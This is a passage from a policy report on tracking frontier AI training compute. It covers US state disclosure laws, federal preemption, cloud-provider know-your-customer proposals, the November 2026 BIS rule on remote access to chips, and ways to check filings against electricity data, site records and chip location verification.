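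The panel also went further on computing than either state's law. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that it recommended developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. If the developer in the example gave 10,000 of its 100,000 chips to AI agents that design and test new models, the proposed disclosure would reveal that use. The use would not add to any model's training total or change the threshold calculation unless the results went into the model.

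California would have to define "using AI to develop AI" carefully, because the phrase covers both an engineer who asks a model to fix one line of code and a system that runs a thousand experiments overnight. If companies define it differently, officials won't be able to compare their totals. The power to order a company to switch off a model might also lead to better records, because officials with that power will want to know which data centres the model runs in.

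Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". He didn't mention computing disclosures in that statement, so lawmakers may give those up in negotiations.

### Preemption and the federal drafts

Federal law could end all of this by displacing state law, which is called preemption. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also led to the proceeding, described earlier, on a federal disclosure standard. The president can't cancel a state statute by order, so the order's effect depends on courts, agencies with powers from Congress, or Congress itself.

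So far, the order has not stopped the frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order and signed its final version three months later. SB 53 took effect on schedule, and in July National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advised companies on duties already in force. Illinois also passed its law. The order may still have made the states more cautious, but New York's main retreat, replacing its own definitions with California's, followed an agreement between the governor and the legislature about objections to the bill's drafting.

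Only Congress can settle the dispute for the whole country. Federal drafts include the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, but neither had replaced the state laws by 18 November 2026. On that date, Newsom was still complaining that the federal government had failed to create any meaningful oversight.

A national law's effect on compute reporting would depend on how it treated each filing. Congress could move incident reports to a federal office fairly easily, since companies already prepare them and the Super Intelligence Force has been considering a similar duty. It could also move the quarterly summaries, and a federal office might protect them better. If Congress ended the summaries, no public document would replace them, because companies send them only to officials.

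New York's law puts the duty to register and the charge that funds DIGIT in the same section. If Congress preempted that section, the state might lose both the registry and DIGIT's income. DIGIT could then still have the right to receive incident reports but no money from developers to pay staff to read them.

An expiry date in the federal law could also disrupt reporting. Preemption generally suspends a state law rather than repealing it, so New York's duties could revive if the federal provisions lapsed after a few years. By then, the state's office might have no staff, and its records would have a gap. If the federal filing duty expired before the ban on state rules, developers would not have to file with either government until the ban ended. A bill can avoid this by making both expire on the same day and giving states enough notice to reopen their offices.

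### One national rule or several state ones

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for a single rule in his testimony to Congress, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. He counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country. States are usually defended as places to experiment with policy, but he argued that this defence fails when one or two large states effectively set the rules for everyone. A company can't easily build one model for New York and another for Ohio, so it follows the stricter state's rules everywhere.

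The argument is stronger for AI law in general than for these three statutes. Most of those 1,000 bills have nothing to do with frontier developers. A company can meet both incident deadlines by sending both states the same report within 72 hours. It will owe eight quarterly summaries a year instead of four, but it can reuse much of the text. Illinois's audits will cost more, but a company with over $500 million in revenue can afford them.

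The argument for a national rule is stronger when the rule covers computing itself. State frontier laws apply to a company because its models have a connection to the state, wherever it trains them. But a state could most easily impose a duty on the owners of large clusters for machines within its own borders, and many of the largest are elsewhere. Fifty legislatures would have to act to produce a complete list of sites, whereas the 2023 order covered the whole country in one sentence. A federal office could also ask for locations and capacities that companies might hesitate to give a state agency with a handful of staff.

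Supporters of state laws mostly agree that a national standard is desirable. Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good one, and Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed California's auditing laws, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But they oppose losing the state rules before Congress has written a replacement. Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and then tell the states to do nothing either.

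State laws are also harder to reverse suddenly. A president ended the 2023 order with one signature, but ending the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would take an act of Congress or repeal by all three legislatures. States also learn from one another. New York shortened California's reporting deadline and added a registry, Illinois added audits, and Newsom's panel now wants to cut California's deadline to 48 hours. Ziosi and her co-authors hope that this experience will inform federal policy.

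The two sides disagree less about transparency rules than about AI regulation as a whole. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around publishing and following safety frameworks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), calls mandated transparency the right starting point. An opinion article on Fox News proposes that Washington set one standard for the most powerful systems and that states handle more local matters.

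Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a federal standard should be a minimum or a maximum. With a minimum, Congress could require every large developer and cluster owner to report its computing, and New York could keep its registry and ask for more. Thierer's objection would still stand, because the strictest state would still in effect set the standard. With a maximum, companies would have one set of forms, but states could no longer require information that Congress had left out. For anyone who wants compute records, a maximum is therefore worth accepting only if the federal form covers compute.

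## Identifying who rents the computing power

The European and state duties fall on developers, so an authority may never hear of a large training run if the developer doesn't report it. But when the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider also knows about the run, because it has to set the chips aside, keep them running and send a bill. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule makes use of what the provider knows.

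Renting matters because a developer can train a very large model without buying any chips. The developer in the earlier example could rent its 100,000 H100s for 60 days. An investigator using sales records could then trace the chips to the provider, but not to the developer.

In the United States, the main worry has been foreign customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after Washington restricted exports of those chips to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the chips could apparently still rent them lawfully in those countries.

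### What a provider can see

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made an early case for such a rule in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They took the idea from banks, which must verify who their clients are. Under their scheme, providers would check customers whose use of computing exceeds a threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Officials would adjust the threshold over time so that it covers only developers of the most capable models. Egan and Heim also saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's computing or cut off access at any time, while an exporter can't easily take back a chip.

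In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues look more closely at what providers know. They propose four roles for a provider: securing its customers' AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules against violators. Record keeping and verification depend on information that isn't confidential and that providers largely already have. They argue that a provider can use this information to work out roughly how much computing power a customer used and whether the customer was training a model or running one.

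The bill gives an upper limit on the amount of computation. In the example, it would show 144 million H100-hours, which is 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP if every chip ran at its 16-bit peak throughout. The real figure is lower because utilisation was 40 percent, which the provider might estimate from the chips' power draw. The bill doesn't show the numerical precision, however, and the upper limit doubles if the customer trained with 8-bit numbers.

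The provider can look at how the chips behave together to tell training from inference. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy, regular traffic between them. Inference usually uses smaller groups of chips, and its volume rises and falls with users' demand. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model generates attempts during training, which looks like inference. A scientific simulation may also resemble training from the outside.

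None of this reveals what the model is for. To find out whether a customer is training a chatbot, a weather model or a tool for finding software flaws, the provider would have to read the customer's code or data, or ask. Heim and colleagues want providers to avoid reading code or data, since customers keep trade secrets and personal data on rented machines. Asking produces another self-report, although the provider can at least compare the answer with the bill.

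A customer can also divide its work among providers. If the developer in the example rented a third of its chips from each of three providers, each provider would supply about 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, below a threshold of 10^26. Joining three sites into one training run is difficult, but a developer could more easily place separate stages with separate providers. Only an office that received all three providers' records could calculate the total.

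### The proposal of January 2024

The American proposal began as a measure against foreign hackers who rented American servers to disguise where they were working from. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers, legally termed infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers, to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order relied on a law that lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency.

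Executive Order 14110 added AI in October 2023 by telling Commerce to require reports when a foreign customer used an American provider to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. BIS combined the two orders in a proposed rule on 29 January 2024, three days after it sent out its AI survey.

Each provider would have needed a written customer identification programme. It would first have established whether a customer, or anyone with substantial control of it or at least 25 percent of its ownership, was foreign. For foreign customers, the provider would then have collected and verified:

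- the name and address;
- the means and source of payment;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer used the account, with the times.

The provider would have had to keep these records for two years after the account closed and certify its programme to Commerce every year. It could have asked for an exemption if it ran an approved programme to deter abuse of its services. Commerce would also have gained the power to restrict or ban accounts for particular foreign customers or whole countries.

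Under a separate rule for AI training, a provider would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's large training run after the deal took place or the provider learned of it. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and details of how the customer trained the model and protected it from theft. The 2023 order's thresholds for training compute and cluster speed applied until Commerce wrote its own technical definition.

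Those details would have helped with monitoring. If the developer in the example had been a foreign company renting from an American provider, the government would have had its name and the size and dates of its run, and the provider could have checked the size against what it billed. But the duty to report depended on what the provider knew, and a provider that rents out bare machines may know little about what customers run on them.

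Resellers made customers harder to identify. A foreign company can rent computing power in bulk from an American provider and resell it, so the provider may see one customer where there are hundreds. BIS wanted American providers to make sure that their foreign resellers, which Commerce could not easily reach, ran their own identification programmes. A reseller would have told the provider about a large training run within 15 days, and the provider would have passed the report on to Commerce within 30. The provider would have had to end its relationship with any reseller that failed to comply and didn't correct the problem.

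### Cost, privacy and lost business

Cloud companies and their trade associations objected to the cost. The identification duty had no minimum purchase size and covered free trials, so it would have applied even to someone in Brazil renting a small server for a website. Many providers sell such servers automatically, within minutes, for a few dollars a month. Verifying each buyer's identity and owners could cost more than the provider earns from the sale.

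Cost is a strong objection to identifying every customer, but it matters little for AI training. Very few customers rent enough chips to train with 10^26 operations, and a provider negotiates contracts of that size individually, so it must already know who will pay a bill of more than $100 million. Egan and Heim's threshold therefore meets the cost objection, and BIS might have had an easier time with a rule that covered only large AI clusters. But BIS couldn't have dropped small customers entirely, because an attacker who wants to hide behind an American server needs to rent only one.

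Critics also worried about privacy. Providers would have stored access times, internet addresses and payment details for large numbers of foreigners, and European data-protection law might have prevented some of this collection. Criminals could get around the checks with stolen identities, and then honest customers would lose privacy for little gain. Heim and colleagues propose using information about the amount and type of computing rather than the customer's data. This protects the contents of a model reasonably well, but not the customer's plans. A competitor who learned that a company had reserved 100,000 chips for the spring would know a good deal about what it was building.

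The commercial objection was that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries that asked fewer questions. A website owner could switch in an afternoon, while someone who needs 100,000 advanced chips has fewer alternatives. Some do exist, however, and Egan and Heim accepted that the scheme would work for long only if other governments adopted similar rules.

BIS is not known to have issued a final version of the proposal, though it doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn it. American cloud providers have therefore never had to follow its identification or reporting requirements. The duty to report foreign training runs lost its legal basis when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued himself, apparently remains in force, so Commerce could still finalize the identification requirement.

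### The idea moves into export control

Export controls addressed rented computing by regulating the hardware. BIS published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for the United States' closest allies and for small orders. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit for small orders as 26,900,000 TPP a year per recipient. That was roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

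Under the *AI Diffusion Rule* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), large cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad. An American company with the widest authorisation would have had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and file reports with BIS. The rule also added a warning sign to BIS's guidance for exporters, which covered cloud providers helping to train one of the most advanced closed models for a company based in certain countries. The AI report in the 2024 proposal covered the same activity, but under the guidance the provider was supposed to stop and investigate rather than send the government a form.

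Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but shortly before then BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. BIS issued a policy statement in its place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Under the statement, supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies is a warning sign of possible military or weapons use. A foreign company that does such training could be added to the Entity List, which restricts its access to American goods.

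Policy then moved on several tracks without settling what a cloud provider could do:

- In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. It would give BIS explicit power over remote use of controlled technology.
- The same month, a rule in the Federal Register on chip exports to China required the recipient to run strict KYC checks against unauthorised remote access as a condition of the licence.
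- In March, the administration withdrew a draft of new chip export rules.
- On 31 May, BIS issued guidance that a licence was still necessary for exports to companies with headquarters in China, even if the chips went to another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces that duty to 2023 and notes that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule left it untouched.

None of this made clear whether a Malaysian company could buy chips for itself and rent them to a Chinese one. BIS had previously advised that export controls didn't cover supplying computing capacity, because the provider doesn't ship any goods, software or technology to the user.

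### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the question in an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, the effective date, and Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) lists the rule in the 19 November issue as document 2026-23529. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms the date. Accounts differ about when the rule began. BIS announced it on 15 November and released the text a day later, and several law firms wrote about it before publication.

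If a data-centre company in Norway orders 2,000 H100s, the supplier has to consider who will use the data centre before shipping them. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 760 H100s or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides each application individually, and the usual exceptions for exporters don't apply.

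"Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so the supplier can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects the supplier to obtain, and be able to produce, information about how the data centre checks its customers. The checks should cover who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer, because BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from renting through spin-offs. If the Norwegian company can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

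Suppose the Norwegian company's records show one Chinese customer renting 500 H100s, or 7.9 million TPP. The supplier can ship without a licence, but it must tell the Norwegian company that a later change could require one. Expanding to 800 chips the following summer would raise the customer's access to 12.7 million TPP. BIS treats this as a transfer within the country, even though no chips move, so the Norwegian company needs a licence before making the change. Splitting the order between Norway and Sweden wouldn't avoid the licence requirement if the two sites share work as one system, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together.

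The restriction also covers computing that someone else rents for a restricted company's benefit. Jones Day explains that a licence may be needed when a customer uses remote access to train or supply models for restricted companies. If a Singaporean firm with no Chinese owners rented 1,000 of the chips to train a model for a Chinese client, an ordinary customer list would show only the Singaporean firm. The data centre would have to ask what the model was for and whether anyone else was paying for it, which is much harder than checking a company's ownership.

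Commercial recommender systems are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the definition covers systems built and used only to rank, filter or suggest products and content. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify. The data centre may struggle to confirm that a system qualifies, since the same chips can run a recommender system at one time and a language model at another.

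### The 90-day period and the older rule

Data centres that were already providing this much computing to restricted companies when the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may face export restrictions. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift or clearly define the "significant" computing that triggers this duty, although BIS seems to mean the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

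The applications could give BIS its first organised picture of who rents computing to Chinese companies, and on what scale. Data centres that cut their service to just below the threshold before February would probably not appear in it. Neither would those that ignore the deadline, unless a supplier later asks them for their customer records.

Operators also have a reason to hesitate before applying for a licence for an existing service, because the application could give BIS evidence of a past violation. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a restricted company remotely used more than 50 percent of a data centre's computing. A facility with 200 H100s, all rented to a Chinese company, is far below 12,000,000 TPP but would need a licence under the 2023 rule. BIS wants companies that broke that rule to come forward voluntarily.

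Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and National Law Review is sarcastic about a prohibition that companies supposedly overlooked for three years. The criticism seems fair, because BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing wasn't an export. BIS's claims also affect the quality of the records, since operators who fear punishment for their 2024 arrangements will be careful about what they disclose in 2027.

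### Monthly reports from five countries

The rule adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities. In the five countries, a supplier doesn't need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports to BIS every month.

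As set out in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must give:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the export classification, product name and product code;
- the TPP, quantity and date.

If a supplier sent 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips to an American cloud company's site in Malaysia in January 2027, its report would be due on 1 February and would show about 360 million TPP. These reports are close to the chip registry that Sastry and colleagues described, at least for American companies in five countries. BIS could use them to track how much capacity these companies are building there each month.

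However, the reports cover only shipments that use the exclusion, and they don't require cloud providers to report their customers each month. A shipment to an American company's site in Norway requires no report, and a shipment to a Malaysian company in Malaysia requires a licence application instead. BIS will have to combine two kinds of paperwork to get a full picture of even one of the five countries.

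Most of the customer information stays with companies. The supplier collects it from the data centre and keeps it in case BIS asks for it. BIS therefore doesn't have to store thousands of customer lists that spies would like to steal, but nobody in government routinely compares different data centres' answers. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of four unrelated operators, each operator could truthfully describe its service as below the threshold.

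### What the rule leaves out

The rule's largest omission is data centres in the United States. National Law Review concludes that the rule's text doesn't cover computing rented from a chip in Texas, because that chip hasn't been exported. A Chinese company could apparently rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the new requirement, though renting them in Norway would trigger it. BIS may have other ways to intervene, such as restrictions on particular companies, but the 2024 proposal would have covered this customer directly.

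Neither covers domestic customers. If an American developer rents 100,000 chips from an American provider, the November rule doesn't require the provider to identify the developer to anyone. If the same developer rents them in Norway, the data centre's records need to show only that the developer isn't a restricted company. French, Japanese and Indian developers are in the same position. The rule therefore omits most of the companies that currently train the largest models.

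The government won't routinely learn the purpose of a training run either. Purpose comes up when a company claims the recommender exemption or works for a restricted client, and BIS can ask about it in a licence application. But no provider has to report that a customer is training a model, when the training started or how many operations the customer expects to use. The threshold is based on the speed of the chips a customer can use, so a customer with 800 H100s exceeds it whether it keeps them for a week or two years.

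The rule also doesn't control chips that don't depend on American technology. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, in *The Business Times*, says the strongest argument against tighter controls is that if Chinese customers can't use Nvidia's chips, Huawei gets a protected home market in which to improve its own. A shift to Huawei's chips would also hinder monitoring by moving some computing to suppliers that have no reason to answer American questions.

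The commercial objection to the 2024 proposal is now somewhat weaker. That proposal applied to American providers, so a foreign customer could avoid it by choosing a foreign one. The November rule is tied to the chips, so the Norwegian company faces the same requirements as an American company operating in Norway. A customer who wants to avoid the questions has to find a provider that uses different hardware.

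### Legal doubts and the defence bill

Before November, BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote computing. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for everything in the rule.

The duty at the point of sale looks the most legally secure, because the supplier is exporting chips and governments have long restricted exports according to their intended use. Treating a new rental contract as a transfer is harder to justify, because the chips haven't moved or changed hands. If a challenge to that part succeeded, suppliers would still have to ask questions before delivery, but data centres would be free to change customers afterwards. Challenges may be rare, though, because the export-control statute exempts BIS from most ordinary review of agency rules, and few chip companies want to quarrel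 with the office that grants their licences.

Congress could settle the matter in the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for decades. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had approved adding three chip measures to the bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block licences for sales of advanced chips to countries such as China, the Chip Security Act concerns tracking where chips are, and the MATCH Act deals with chip-making equipment. The final text was still to come, and the bill had not yet passed.

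It isn't clear whether the package will cover rented computing. The Business Times describes the remote-access bill as a separate measure that would stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia capacity in Malaysia and Singapore. That bill isn't one of the three that Eastland names. If the final version of the AI OVERWATCH Act contains remote-access provisions, they would pass with the defence bill, but as of early December there is no firm report that it does.

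If the Remote Access Security Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it and win another House vote. The new Congress would probably be receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties for stricter chip controls, and the Democrats who take over both chambers in January have promised more investigations. Pressure grew on 1 December, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of its chips had reached China, but maintained that the company had obeyed the law.

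### Continuity or a different policy

The two customer-identification measures look alike from a compliance department's desk. In both, a company has to find out who its customers are, trace their owners and keep the records. They differ in almost everything else:

| | Proposal of January 2024 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Emergency powers | Export control |
| Who makes the checks | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres |
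| Customers of concern | All foreign customers | Companies from China, Macau and other embargoed countries |
| Location of the chips | Any service by an American provider, including in the United States | Outside the United States |
| Size that triggers the main duty | None for identification, 10^26 operations for a training report | Access to more than 12,000,000 TPP |
| What the government receives | Annual certifications and reports on large foreign training runs | Licence applications, recommender filings and some monthly shipment reports |
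| Status in December 2026 | Never made final | In force |

The 2026 rule also has a different aim from the 2024 proposal. Under the proposal, the government would have learned from reports which foreigners were training large models on American services, and most of that training could have gone ahead. The 2026 rule is meant to stop certain companies from getting computing power without permission. If it succeeds, those companies will rent less, and BIS will have fewer of them to learn about.

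That makes it a different policy, though some of what companies build to comply with it could also support a wider policy. Data centres that had never traced their customers' owners now have a commercial reason to do so, because suppliers may otherwise refuse to sell to them. They also have to work out how much computing each group of customers can use across linked sites. Egan and Heim's scheme would need data centres to do both. A data centre that can do so could record every customer above 12,000,000 TPP, wherever its headquarters are, with little extra work.

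The law is the harder part. Export controls cover goods and technology that leave the country or reach foreigners, and the emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal also cover dealings with foreigners. Neither is a natural basis for identifying an American company that rents chips in Texas. The government might get that information through a Defense Production Act survey while that power lasts, but a permanent duty would need a new statute. None of the three chip measures going into the defence bill appears to create such a duty.

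## Checking filings against chips, electricity and sites

An authority can check a developer's filing against a cloud provider's bills only if the developer rents its chips. If the developer owns its cluster, the authority could compare the filing with records kept by outsiders, such as the company that sold the chips, the utility that supplies the power and the officials who approved the building. None of these records measures training compute directly, so the authority has to convert chips or kilowatt-hours into operations, and the conversion is imprecise enough that quite a large false statement could go undetected.

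### What an electricity meter shows

The example cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 MW if each chip accounts for 1.5 kW. The chip itself takes a little under half of that, at its rated 700 watts. The rest goes to the other parts of the server, the network, storage and cooling. Over 60 days, the cluster would use:

100,000 × 1.5 kW × 1,440 hours = 216 million kWh, or 216 GWh

Officials can also estimate the number of chips from a site's power use. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the power of Colossus, a supercomputer built by the AI company xAI, at around 300 MW, which would mean about 200,000 chips at 1.5 kW each. An official who saw the example site drawing a steady 150 MW, but didn't know what equipment it held, might assume anything from 1.25 to 1.75 kW per chip. The estimate would then be between 86,000 and 120,000 chips, a range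 narrow enough to distinguish a very large cluster from a medium-sized one.

Estimating training compute from electricity is much harder. For H100s using 16-bit numbers at 30 to 50 percent utilisation, the range is 1.5 to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, as given earlier. If the chips might have used 8-bit numbers, the upper figure rises to about 5 × 10^26. If the site might also hold newer chips that do twice as much work per kilowatt-hour, it rises to 10^27, nearly seven times the lower figure. An official who knows the chip type and numerical precision can therefore narrow the range a great deal.

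Suppose the official knows both, and the developer used 2.05 × 10^26 FLOP but declares 9 × 10^25 to stay under the American threshold of 10^26. The declared figure implies a utilisation of about 18 percent, low enough to justify some questions. If the developer declares 1.6 × 10^26 instead, the implied utilisation is 31 percent, and nothing looks wrong. The official can therefore use electricity data to catch a developer that hides half of a run, but probably not one that hides a fifth.

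An electricity meter also shows where the power was used, and hourly readings show when the load rose and fell. The readings don't show whose model the chips were working on, so if an owner rents chips to three developers, a single reading covers all three. A steady load is also weak evidence of training, because an operator that serves customers can produce the same pattern by filling the quiet hours with other work. According to Ansari, no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

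The method works best on the largest runs. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day, according to Ansari's review. That is an average of 150 kW, a thousandth of what the example cluster draws, and it could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre's load.

### Europe's register of data centres

The European Union already collects electricity figures from individual data centres, for reasons unrelated to AI models. According to EUDCA, the European data-centre trade association, every operator with an installed computing-equipment demand of at least 500 kW must report by 15 May each year, even if its government has not yet put the energy directive into national law. Operators report to a European database or a national platform, depending on the country.

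Data Center Dynamics' *Emissions reporting scheme for European data centers approved* lists the main fields operators report, including floor area, installed power, energy consumption, data volumes, water use, temperature settings, reuse of waste heat and use of renewable energy. Operators also report power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. If the example site has a PUE of 1.2, 125 MW of its 150 MW goes to computing equipment, so an official doesn't have to guess how much goes to cooling.

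The 500 kW threshold corresponds to about 400 H100s, which would need two years at 40 percent utilisation to perform 10^25 operations. The database should therefore include nearly every site in the EU that could train a systemic-risk model within a reasonable time. No AI law gives a government such a complete list of sites, although an operator can ignore an energy reporting duty as easily as any other.

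The database is slow, however. If the example run takes place in the EU in March and April 2027, its electricity use is not due to be reported until May 2028, and then only as part of a single figure for the year. A cluster that draws 150 MW all year uses about 1,300 GWh, and that total would not show that 216 GWh went to the run.

Information about the equipment itself is newer and less complete. Operators have to report the capacity of computing equipment only if they installed it after 6 June 2024, according to EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*. AI companies replace their chips quickly, so this gap should shrink by itself.

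The public sees much less than officials do, because the database publishes aggregated figures under the European Commission's regulation. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* cites an International Energy Agency figure of around 68 TWh for electricity use by EU data centres in 2024. The example run would be about 0.3 percent of that. The directive also requires member states to make sites publish some information themselves, as the European Commission (2026) notes in a draft regulation. How much they publish in practice depends on national choices, according to EUDCA.

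A new rating scheme may make more of the records public. The Commission sent the regulation for the scheme to the European Parliament and the member states in October 2026 for two months' scrutiny. According to Mondaq's *Data Centres*, the database will issue a public label for each site above 500 kW by 15 August 2027 and every year after that. The underlying indicators include the site's renewable energy consumption and its renewable energy factor, which is the share of its total energy that comes from renewable sources. If a label gives both, anyone can calculate the site's total energy consumption by dividing the first by the second.

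The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also runs the energy database, but the Office couldn't make much use of the database today. A provider that files a notification for a systemic-risk model doesn't have to say where it trained the model, so the Office wouldn't know which site to look up. It would probably also need legal permission to see confidential figures that operators submitted for energy policy. Asking for the training site in the notification would create almost no extra work for providers and would let the Office check the filing against the site's energy record.

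### American surveys, grid connections and satellite images

American federal energy statistics are less suitable. The Energy Information Administration has long collected electricity sales from utilities as totals by state and class of customer, so its figures do not show how much any single data centre uses. In early 2024 it sent a compulsory emergency survey to cryptocurrency miners, who also fill large buildings with specialised chips. The miners sued over the hurried procedure, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. An energy survey of AI sites could fail in the same way if officials skipped the normal public comment period.

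Utilities already hold much better records than the federal government. Drawing 150 MW from a public grid requires an agreement that gives the site, the capacity and the date, and the utility then meters the customer's use. These agreements come early. Epoch AI gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion cluster, which is planned to exceed 1.5 GW. A government that could read connection agreements would learn of the biggest sites years before any training run there. But some planned sites never open, because companies may apply in several places and build in one. The customer named in the agreement may be a property company that doesn't yet know who will rent the building.

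A site can avoid the grid by generating its own power, but it then needs fuel and usually an emissions permit, which create a different set of records. Building permits and permits for backup generators are often public, so outside researchers can check sites without any legal powers.

Satellite images add evidence that the operator doesn't control. An analyst can count the cooling units on a roof, look up their capacity and work out the most heat the site could remove. Since nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, this puts an upper limit on the computing inside. The true amount may be far lower, because a company can install the cooling for a hall before the chips arrive. Infrared images, which Ansari lists as a way to find undeclared data centres, show whether a building is giving off heat. Neither kind of image can distinguish a training cluster from an ordinary cloud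 site of the same size.

Images and permits are most useful for checking whether a list of sites is complete, which is the task self-reports are worst for. They work well for a 150 MW site but poorly for 3,000 chips, which would draw about 4.5 MW, on one floor of an existing building.

### Counting the chips

A supplier's sales records show how many chips a company could have used. Like a cloud provider's bill, they put an upper limit on training compute, but they also cover developers that own their chips. The count should be almost exact on the day of delivery. It gets less reliable as chips fail, sit in storage or move to another owner.

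Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export. The resulting article, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, also cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. The original seller's records would still have shown a lawful sale to India. If the chips were H100s connected in one cluster, they could perform 10^25 operations in about 37 days.

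The Washington security think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require a notification whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip. The monthly reports under the November 2026 export rule do part of this, for some shipments to five countries. But smugglers won't file notifications, so the authority also needs a way to check whether chips are at the location given in the last notice.

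The leading proposal for such a test measures signal delay. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, the chip returns its authenticated identity, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server.

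Suppose the server is in Oslo and the chip should be in a Norwegian data centre. Shenzhen is about 8,500 km away, so a chip there would take at least 57 milliseconds to respond. Its holder could delay the response, but that would only make the chip seem further away. The method doesn't give an exact address or expose the data the chip is processing. It depends on the chip's identity key staying secret, because anyone who extracted the key could have another device respond from Norway.

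A location check would also improve the count. If a company bought 100,000 chips and the check finds 97,000 at the declared site, an inspector can ask to see the other 3,000, which may be broken, switched off or in another country. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends combining the check with a central chip registry, because a measured location means little unless the authority knows where the chip should be.

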